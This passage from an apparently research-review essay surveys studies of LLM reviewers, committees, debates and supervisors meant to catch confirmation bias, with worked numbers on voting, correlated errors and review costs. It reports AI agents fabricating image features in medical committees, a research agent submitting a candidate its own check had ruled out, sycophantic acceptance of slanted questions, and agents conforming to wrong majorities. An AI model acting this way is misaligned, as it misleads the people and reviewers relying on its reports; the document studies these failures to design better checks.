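The author's conclusion is harder to leave out, because the reviewer has to know what it is checking. In the outage example, the scaffold could send the reviewer the question "Did the 14:00 update cause the outage?" instead of a report that an agent has identified the update as the cause. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a request to check has less influence than an assertion. But the question still names a possible cause, and the reviewer may look mainly for evidence of it. If the decision is important enough, the reviewer can make its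 own diagnosis before it sees the author's.

Withholding the author's reasoning has a drawback, because some of that reasoning may be correct and hard to rediscover. Suppose this time the author rightly blames the certificate that expired at 14:08. One server's log shows errors from 14:00, but the author has found that the server's clock runs ten minutes slow. A reviewer that doesn't know this will conclude from the log that the failures began before the certificate expired, and will reject the correct diagnosis. The payment page then stays down while the author and the reviewer resolve the disagreement.

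None of these experiments directly measures how often a separate reviewer objects mistakenly because it lacks the author's context. Song's fresh reviewer raised fewer points that matched no planted error than the reviewer that saw the whole session, so it showed no sign of making more mistaken objections. But Song's test used short documents, which probably contain few choices that only the author can explain. Brown and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring the problem, since the corrections lost there show that outside information can mislead a judge in some cases and improve its verdict in others.

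A compromise is to review in two stages. The reviewer first records a verdict without seeing the author's reasoning. The scaffold then passes on the author's factual claims, but not the author's argument about what they prove. Each claim comes with a pointer to the record that supports it, such as the time log for the slow clock. The reviewer can change its verdict after checking those records.

This should preserve the useful fact about the clock, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from deferring for no good reason. The checklist in Brown and colleagues' test also required evidence and barely reduced the harm. The author would still choose which facts to pass on, and training might teach it to choose the persuasive ones. The scaffold should at least keep the reviewer's first verdict so that a person can see what changed it.

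### When the last reviewer is a person

Many designs, including Drexler's, leave the final decision to a person, who may have the same trouble as Brown and colleagues' judges. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

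Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but the questions didn't help. These participants got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants who did the research did no better overall than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

Seeing a wrong answer from GPT-4 made people more confident in that answer, and researching it made them more confident still. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Some said they had found nothing against GPT-4's answer and took this as support for it.

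That reasoning has some merit. Suppose a person is 75% confident in each of 100 answers, 25 of which are wrong, and her research exposes 10 of the wrong ones. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so she should raise her confidence in each of those 90 to 83%. But she should also reject the 10 wrong answers she found, so her average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. Participants may have missed evidence against those answers or given too much weight to evidence that supported them. Some of the rise could also have come from people who trusted GPT-4 too little at first.

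Poor guidance was part of the problem. Experts reviewed the research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for the items it got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Most participants also lacked training in law or surgery. An engineer reviewing a diagnosis of her own servers would have a better chance of spotting a mistake.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, answers tended to be worse when conversations were longer. They suspect that people mostly gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But if Recchia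 and colleagues are right, the advantage will shrink as models come to know more than the people who check them.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, in which 192 people could question a model before they answered. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers got 73% of the answers right, compared with 69% for those who hadn't and 75% for the model alone. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, where a reviewer is most needed.

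## Do committees and debates correct shared errors or spread them?

One reviewer can miss an error or give up a correct verdict. Several reviewers might do better, but how much better depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five committee members is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly three members are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0% of the time, and all five 16.8% of the time. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time.

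Now suppose all five members share one opinion in 60% of cases, perhaps because the same misleading record sways them all, and judge independently in the rest. The majority is then right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 83.7% = 75.5% of cases. Adding four members raises accuracy by 5.5 points instead of 13.7.

A vote can even lower accuracy, because 70% may be an average over easy and hard questions. Suppose each member is right 90% of the time on the easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, but only 40% of the time on the hard ones, where the wrong answer looks more plausible. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy questions and 32% of the hard ones, or 72% overall. A committee of thousands would get almost all the easy questions right and almost all the hard ones wrong, so it would score about 60%, compared with 70% for a single member.

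Voting favors whichever answer most members lean towards, so if the timing of the update misleads most of them, a larger committee is even more likely to blame the update.

### How often models make the same mistake

Designers often mix models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%.

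Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models become more similar as they become more capable. If that still holds, using models from different companies will help a committee of the best models less than it would help a committee of weaker ones.

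*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) attributes some of the agreement between models on answers marked wrong to flawed questions, where the models may have been right and the answer key wrong. All 37 of its models were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. Every model picked the same option on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six more.

A simple formula converts the correlation between members' errors into a number of independent votes:

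effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of members and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two members. Five members count as five independent members if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only about one and a half in the example where they share an opinion 60% of the time, which makes *ρ* 0.6. Adding members never raises this effective number above 1/*ρ*.

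*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 language model judges to check labels on products sold online. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes on three sets of questions about short texts, and that the first five judges provided most of that value.

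Such a panel is worth having if it is more accurate than its best judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* was. The panel of nine beat its best judge on only one of three sets of questions, by 0.2 percentage points, and did worse by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A designer could therefore do better by using the best model alone, though she may not know in advance which one that is. Discussion might also help if a model with the right answer could convince the others, since at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

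### Why discussion might add nothing

In most tests of debate, each agent answers alone, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and may revise its own answer. After a few rounds, the agents vote. There are no assigned sides and no judge. Du and colleagues introduced this format in 2023 and reported that it beat a single GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But a group gets several attempts at each question, so beating a single agent doesn't show that the discussion helped.

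*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of discussion from that of voting by comparing debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. It also proposes a mathematical model in which discussion does not change an agent's belief in the right answer on average.

In a simple version of this model with five agents, each agent's belief is an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average 3.5 of the five new balls are right, so the expected share of right balls is (7 + 3.5) ÷ (10 + 5) = 70%, the same as before. The share can still change in a particular discussion. If four agents answer correctly, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only two do, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. Mathematicians call a process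 whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

In this example, the majority vote is right slightly less often after the discussion (82.6% of the time) than before it (83.7%). After one round, all five agents have added the same five balls, so a run of unlucky draws affects everyone.

The result assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one ball. If agents find correct arguments more convincing than incorrect ones, discussion will raise their belief in the right answer. The model's favourable result for voting assumes that the right answer starts out as the most likely one. If a shared bias makes a wrong answer the most likely, a larger vote will settle on that answer instead.

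In the experiments, five copies of a small model answered seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent scored 72.1% on average, and a vote on the agents' first answers scored 76.9%. A debate in which every agent saw all the others' answers scored 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, one agent scored 62.0% and the vote scored 72.4%, while the same kind of debate scored 69.3% after two rounds and 67.6% after five. Debate took more computation than voting because the agents answered again in every round.

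Qwen's loss from debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and two-round debate 73.4%. Llama's vote still beat debate when arithmetic was excluded. The experiments therefore give little reason to add discussion, but they don't show that it usually makes answers worse.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

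A fair comparison of debate and voting gives both the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine separate answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy across 23 small open models.

| Questions | One agent | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
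| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat one agent on everything except arithmetic, where there was little room for improvement, but it never clearly beat the vote and did worse than the vote on common-sense questions. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debating agents also had to read one another's answers. Including that reading, debate processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote and took 1.6 times as long.

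Technical faults can distort such comparisons. The researchers found that long debates had exceeded, without warning, the amount of text some models could read at once. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before they fixed this, and level with it afterwards.

Instead of debating, a single agent can use the same computation to think for longer. *PACE* (2026) reanalyses Tran and Kiela's comparison of debate with a single agent on questions that require several linked facts. With a limit of 100 thinking tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), debate led by 7.7 percentage points, but the limit cut off both systems' reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

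Longer thinking isn't always a substitute for several attempts. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single Qwen agent allowed to write ten times as much as usual solved 43.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 58.8% for debate. However, the single agent stopped long before its limit, so it used fewer tokens than the debate. When agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, they solved 61% and used less than a third as many tokens as the debating agents. A second model, Ministral, solved 48.3% this way and 20.7% with debate.

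Debate sometimes beats voting with the same number of model calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product details that a listing doesn't state outright. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single call. Two agents debating for five rounds did better than five agents debating for two, which also takes ten calls. Debate's 1.2-point advantage over voting is small and comes from one task, but it suggests that the martingale model doesn't describe every debate.

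### Does it help if the members differ?

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, when most members of a team started with the same wrong answer, teams of different models overturned it through discussion 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Nearly all of the correction happened the first time the agents read each other's answers. But at equal cost, a vote on separate answers from the same mixture of models was about one point more accurate than their debate.

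Assigning personalities to copies of one model made them less accurate. On three sets of questions, debates among three agents with nearly identical personas scored 4 to 7 points lower than debates without personas. More varied personas recovered part of this loss. The personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so useful job descriptions might do less harm. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical exam questions, debate scored 84%, compared with 82% for a vote.

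Ferreira and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, as the clearest successes for debate. In both, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, so the debate could bring out facts that were new to the judge. Agents that have the same training and have read the same question have few new facts to tell each other. In the outage example, a debate would be most useful if one agent had searched the server list and another the database, and the judge could check what each reported.

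### Giving up a right answer

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers may have been persuaded, or it may have been going to change it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using five GPT-4o agents. When the agents disagreed on a question, each one reconsidered its answer under three conditions: without seeing the others' answers, after seeing only their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

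The agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing anyone else's. When shown their peers' answers, they switched 29% of the remaining answers to a peer's. Of these 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with a right one, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Agents did favor right answers somewhat. With equal support from peers, they adopted an available right answer 33% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 24% of the time. This contradicts the strict version of the urn model. But about half of the agents that were wrong and hadn't changed their minds on their own had no peer with the right answer to learn from.

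The number of peers who gave an answer mattered more than whether it was correct. In a further test, the researchers wrote the peers' answers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. One correct peer therefore made little difference when the other three agreed on a wrong answer. A lone committee member who has found the two servers without the update might have little more influence.

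On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.9% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on 107 others, and used 57% more tokens. An agent that joins a majority that is already right improves its own score without changing the result of the vote.

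Two earlier papers describe the same pressure. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents most often abandon a right answer when no peer shares it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents who start in a correct majority almost always stay right, and that a debate's success depends on whether agents can overturn a wrong consensus.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examined when agents change their answers. Agents read their peers' messages, then had to answer before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that changed in debate had already changed by this point, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. Two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Much of the argument an agent writes after reading its peers may therefore justify a choice it has already made, as in Mirtaheri and Belkin's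 experiment with planted hints.

Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote for two of the three models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with agents reconsidering alone. Over longer debates, three agents came to count as roughly one independent voter. The increase in unanimous errors is a serious problem if a scaffold goes ahead without asking a person whenever its agents all agree. The scaffold should measure agreement on the agents' first answers, before they have read each other's.

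The number of agents may also matter. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse them. They also found that the effect doesn't change steadily as the group grows.

### When the question leans one way

Members of a committee also share the question, so every copy of the model reads any assumption it contains. For example, "What health risks has science proven that MSG causes?" assumes that the flavouring is harmful. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, call the model's tendency to accept such assumptions "input confirmation bias". As in Xiao and Yu's experiment, it could equally be sycophancy.

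Three small open models answered questions in neutral, positively slanted and negatively slanted forms. A model counted as consistently right on a question only if it answered all three forms correctly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral alone was consistently right on 30% of questions, but only 12% after four copies debated. Phi fell from 21% to 0.2%, and Llama from 4% to 2%.

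These drops may be less reliable than they look. Most of the debate scores on TruthfulQA are multiples of 1/99, which suggests the debates covered about 99 questions rather than all 817. On a set of yes-or-no questions, debate made Phi and Mistral slightly more consistent.

Kim and Torr's own method, called MoLaCE, replaces the group with variants of a single model. It has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on a few pairs of questions that differ only in their slant. They subtract the model's activations for one wording from its activations for the other and average the differences. The result is a direction inside the model that roughly corresponds to slant.
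2. For a new question, they create seven variants of the model by adding this direction to its activations at different strengths, from −3 to 3. At 0 the model is unchanged, and the positive and negative strengths push it in opposite directions.
3. They measure how closely the question itself lines up with the direction, and use this to decide how much weight each variant gets. The model then produces each piece of its answer from the weighted average of the variants' predictions.

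The method needs several variants because no single strength suits every question. On Llama, each strength used alone got between 17% and 38% of the questions right, but for about 70% of the questions, at least one strength produced the right answer. A plain vote among the variants did much worse than the weighted average.

With MoLaCE, Mistral was consistently right on 59% of the TruthfulQA questions, up from 30%, and Llama on 23%, up from 4%. Phi rose only from 21% to 23%. On a set of academic questions, Llama's score fell from 59% to 50%, although its accuracy on each separate wording improved. The models are small and old by current standards, and the method, like Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, needs access to a model's activations.

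A designer without that access could try something similar with prompts, asking one member for evidence that MSG is harmful, another for evidence that it is safe, and a third for what the research shows overall. The members would then not all share the slant of the original question, though these experiments did not test this version.

### Committees of medical specialists

In some medical AI systems, model calls play the roles of a radiologist, a surgeon and other specialists, who discuss a case and agree on an answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested six such systems on 14,400 cases in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025). In some settings the systems were more accurate than the same model working alone, but in many others they were less accurate, especially where the single model was already strong.

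The researchers used another model to look for ten kinds of failure in the discussions. In 16.6% of cases, an agent made up a fact or a feature of an image. In 28.8%, the final decision relied on an agent's title instead of the evidence. In 5.1%, at least one agent had the right answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one. The 5.1% figure understates the risk when agents disagree, because most cases presumably had no correct minority to overrule. For decisions in the second and third rounds, this rate was between 17% and 19%. Those rounds probably had a larger share of difficult and disputed cases, so the extra discussion may not have caused the increase.

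In one case, an agent chose the right answer at first but mistook a label on a specimen for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this false description, and the group unanimously settled on a wrong answer. In another, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging a cancer, and the agent that combined their views treated the contradiction as a difference in wording.

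An agent's assigned specialty was not a reliable guide to which answer was right. In one case, the system adopted its radiologist's wrong answer even though two other specialists had kept the right one. In another, the radiology view was correct, but the majority outvoted it. A rule such as "trust the relevant specialist" would have fixed the second case but not the first. To get both right, a judge would have had to look at the scans again.

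The failure rates are approximate, because doctors rejected 48 of the 200 failures they checked from the auditing model's reports. One of the model's failure categories, in which agents repeat their initial views during discussion, covered 98% of cases. This shows how rarely discussion led agents to re-examine the evidence, but it is limited evidence of harm, since an agent that is right the first time has good reason to repeat itself.

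### Good ideas that only one member has

Open-ended work has no single right answer to vote on, so a committee usually needs a model to combine its members' contributions. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM Council", several models answer a question and rank one another's answers, then a chairman model writes the final response, according to the description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*.

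The blogger Rohit Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, tested what such a council loses. Three models answered eight strategy questions and eight writing tasks. He then produced a final answer in three ways: a fourth model blended the three answers, a council with peer review blended them, or a selector picked one. Two judges rated the ideas in the original answers without knowing which model each idea came from or whether it had survived into a final answer.

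The blended answers kept 22% of the good ideas that only one model had thought of, and the peer-reviewed ones kept 24%. One lost idea, from a plan for recovering corrupted customer data, was to ask customers to confirm their address at their next login. The peer-review council kept more of the good ideas that several models had shared, about a third, so it seems to have favoured what members already agreed on. Krishnan compares this to 1980s research by Stasser and Titus, who found that groups of people mostly discuss information that several members already have.

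Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a final answer of ordinary length can't include everything in three others. The selector kept 37% of the ideas that only one model had, about what picking one of the three answers at random would keep. But it kept only 24% of the shared ideas. An idea in at least two of the three answers should survive a random pick at least two thirds of the time, so the count of shared ideas may be unreliable. Krishnan notes that there were few shared ideas. The loss of ideas that only one model had is better supported, although it also comes from only sixteen tasks.

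A scaffold can protect evidence that only one member found by having each member list its evidence and requiring the judge to accept or reject each item with a reason. This takes more work than a summary, but it would force the judge to address the two servers without the update.

### Which biases average out

A committee can reduce confirmation bias if its members start from different guesses. Each agent may search mainly for evidence that supports its own guess, but together they cover more explanations than one agent would. This works only if the agents don't read each other's guesses before they search, and if a judge compares what they found instead of counting votes.

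If every agent in the outage example suspects the update because it is the obvious explanation, they all have the same confirmation bias and the committee will reinforce it. The same applies when the bias comes from something all the members see, such as a user's suggestion or the order of search results. Xiao and Yu found that putting the wrong document first misled nine of their ten models, so a committee of several of these models could easily be misled together. The scaffold can help by showing the results to different members in a different order and leaving the user's suggestion out of some members' prompts, because a bias is more likely to cancel out when it pushes members in different directions.

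Motivated reasoning is harder to deal with in this way. If training has rewarded a model for reassuring answers, every copy of it will lean towards reassurance, whatever order the documents come in. Models from other companies may lean less, or in other directions, but their developers often train them on similar text and reward similar behaviour. None of these studies measured how much motivated reasoning different companies' models share, but the correlations in their ordinary errors suggest that a designer shouldn't count on a mixed committee to remove it. It would be better to give the committee a check whose result doesn't depend on what any member prefers, such as restoring the old version on one server to see whether the payments go through.

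## Do these structures help in real work, and when are they worth the cost?

In most of the tests described so far, the evidence was short and chosen in advance. Agents that do scientific research or forecast events usually have to gather their own evidence, and much of it is irrelevant or conflicting.

### How research agents treat evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026). Some tasks mostly involved following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a sample by adding chemicals and watching what happened. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

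The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in a sample of the agents' records, along with the connections between them. Human experts who checked 25 records mostly agreed with its labels. In 68% of the records, the agent at least once obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

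In one case, an agent was trying to identify a compound from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its favoured candidate and saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote that this ruled out the candidate, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the same candidate as its answer. As with the research agent described earlier, an instruction to look for counter-evidence would not have helped. A separate judge that had to account for every contradiction in the record might have stopped it.

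These percentages don't measure confirmation bias directly, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and some unused results don't matter. Agents did best on the procedural tasks, even though they left evidence unused most often there (82% of records, against 60% in the hypothesis-driven tasks).

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent succeeds. The underlying model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained. The task and its scope accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They concluded that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning.

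The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. It compared two scaffolds that each ran a single agent in a simple loop. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests as ordinary text, and in the other it called the tools through a structured interface. The researchers deliberately left out debate and other multi-agent designs. The 1.5% is therefore evidence that the way a single agent calls its tools hardly matters, but it is almost no evidence about whether a reviewer would help.

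In a more relevant experiment, they gave some agents the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run. This helped on procedural tasks, but on hypothesis-driven tasks agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. A reviewer that gives the author a good hint and then hands the work back may therefore achieve little on hypothesis-driven tasks. However, they did not test objections to particular mistakes, which differ from hints given at the start.

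### What a supervisor adds to a forecast

Forecasting is a good test of these designs because outcomes eventually show which forecasts were right. The commenter in the LessWrong discussion hoped that more rational agents could take part in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the same question separately, and each gives a probability. A supervisor reads their reasoning, identifies where they disagree, and runs its own searches to settle those points, for example by looking up how often similar events have happened. It then gives a new forecast and rates how confident it is that the new forecast is better. If that confidence is high, the system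 uses the supervisor's forecast. Otherwise, it keeps the average of the ten. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%, because the researchers found that language models are too cautious.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how adding or changing one part of the system affected its Brier score on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions.

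| Change to the system | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agents search the news | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Average ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Replace the average with a supervisor that only reads the forecasts | 0.1140 | 0.1168 |
| Add a supervisor that also searches | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Move the average away from 50% by formula | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

The supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than a plain average of them. According to Alur and colleagues, it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The supervisor that could also search did better than the average, but this improvement was only about a third as large as the improvement from averaging ten forecasts instead of using one.

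Even this small gain is uncertain. The researchers' significance tests compare the complete system with people and with other forecasters, but don't cover this step. A single forecast scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, a gap slightly larger than the supervisor's gain, though single forecasts vary more than averages of ten. It's also unclear whether the supervisor still helps once the formula has corrected for caution. The researchers describe applying the formula to the plain average, which gives 0.1076, the same score they report for the whole system with its supervisor.

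A supervisor may get more from reading other agents' reasoning if developers train it for the job. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a model trained to reconcile several forecasts. When the researchers gave it the forecasts without the reasoning behind them, its improvement over the original forecasts fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

The formula's success suggests that adding a critic can make forecasts worse. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.035, and if it doesn't, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.66. This adjustment improved the overall score, so the averaged forecasts must have been too close to 50%. Confirmation bias should make an agent overconfident, and a critic is supposed to lower its confidence. In this system, a critic that mostly pulled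 forecasts towards 50% would have made them worse. Some of the ten agents may still have searched one-sidedly on particular questions, but averaging probably hid that.

The full system scored 0.1076 on 498 questions, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. So on these questions the commenter's rational agents would not beat the market by themselves, but they seem to add information that the price doesn't reflect. Search contributes more to that success than the supervisor does.

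### Giving each forecaster different evidence

Forecasters that all read the same documents may make the same mistake. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to prevent this by splitting up the evidence. They used 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. All three agents read the most relevant half, and the scaffold divided the rest among them. With 30 documents, each agent would read 15 shared documents and five that no other agent received. The agents made their forecasts, read one another's probabilities and reasoning, and forecast again.

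The system's Brier score was 12 to 18% better than those of the strongest alternatives. Most of the gain disappeared when the agents all read the same documents or when they stopped sharing their reasoning. This supports the previous section's suggestion that discussion is most useful when group members have different facts to share.

Li and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model, in which part of an agent's error comes from the shared evidence and part from its own. If *s* is the share of evidence that everyone reads, and the two kinds of error vary equally, then the correlation between two agents' errors is

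correlation = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

When every agent reads all the evidence, *s* is 1 and so is the correlation. When half the evidence is shared, the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. Three agents then count as 1.5 independent ones instead of one, by the formula for effective votes in the previous section. The real number is probably lower than 1.5, because all three agents run on the same model and may misread different documents in the same way.

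The system's method of combining forecasts could also reintroduce bias. It gives more weight to forecasts further from 50%, on the assumption that a more confident agent has stronger evidence. But an agent can be confident because it has missed the evidence against its view. In the earlier table of odds, the agent that searched one-sidedly reached 32 to 1, while the one that found half the evidence on each side reached 2 to 1. Under this weighting, the first would count five times as much as the second.

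When agents find their own documents, a scaffold can't divide the documents among them in advance, but it can still assign them different things to research. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system in which a planner splits the question into several angles, a separate agent researches each one, and another combines their reports.

### What the extra calls cost

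Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product in which a lead agent plans the research and hands parts of it to subagents, which search at the same time. It reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Moving from one agent to several therefore multiplies token use by nearly four.

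Anthropic's multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test, but the two didn't have equal token budgets. In Anthropic's analysis of another test, which asks agents to find obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the system's advantage may therefore come from reading more. Its subagents also divide up the search rather than check one another's conclusions, so the result provides little evidence about whether critics help.

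Money spent on extra roles might do more good if spent on a stronger model. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling the older model's tokens. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise found that the model's reasoning ability matters a great deal. A designer who can afford either a critic or a stronger author model should try the stronger author first.

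*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, using the same tools, prompts and amount of computation for each. Across 260 configurations, the benefit of using several agents depended on how well their organisation suited the task, and a poor match lowered performance. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its multi-agent design suits broad searches that split into separate parts, but not tasks where all the agents need the same context. It found that most programming work has fewer separable parts than these searches.

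Token use per agent can be a misleading measure of cost, because the developer pays for the whole team's tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents that built web applications together used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

These structures affect running time and token use differently. Running searches in parallel cut the time Anthropic's system took on complex questions by up to 90%. Committee members can also work in parallel, so a committee of five uses about five times as many tokens as one agent but needn't take much longer. A reviewer may use few tokens, since it can limit its reading to the records that bear on the author's conclusion, but it always adds a delay because it has to wait for that conclusion.

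### When is a check worth running?

To limit overhead, Herd's scripted review starts with a call that restricts the full check to decisions that matter. He thought spending ten minutes on the evidence against a belief is usually a waste, at least for people, because most beliefs have little effect on anything. He also expected that a check used this sparingly wouldn't reduce an agent's performance much.

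We can turn this into a rule. Run the check when

(errors corrected − correct answers spoiled) × stakes > price

The first two terms are shares of all the agent's answers. The stakes are how much worse it is to act on a wrong answer than on the right one. The price includes computation and delay.

Suppose the agent that looks after the online shop misdiagnoses 20 of every 100 outages. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of the right ones. That is ten corrected and four spoiled, a net gain of six per 100 outages. If each wrong diagnosis costs the shop $500, the review saves an average of 0.06 × $500 = $30 per outage. If the review uses $2 of computation and takes three minutes, during which the shop loses $5 a minute, it costs $17 and is worth running. If it took six minutes, it would cost $32, which is more than it saves.

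If the agent is wrong about only five outages in every 100, the same reviewer corrects two or three diagnoses and spoils nearly five. The shop would lose money by using the reviewer even if it were free, and would lose more if outages were more expensive. High stakes therefore don't justify a check unless the agent is wrong often enough for the reviewer to do more good than harm. With these figures, the agent would have to be wrong about 9% of the time for a free review to break even, and about 15% of the time to justify a price of $17.

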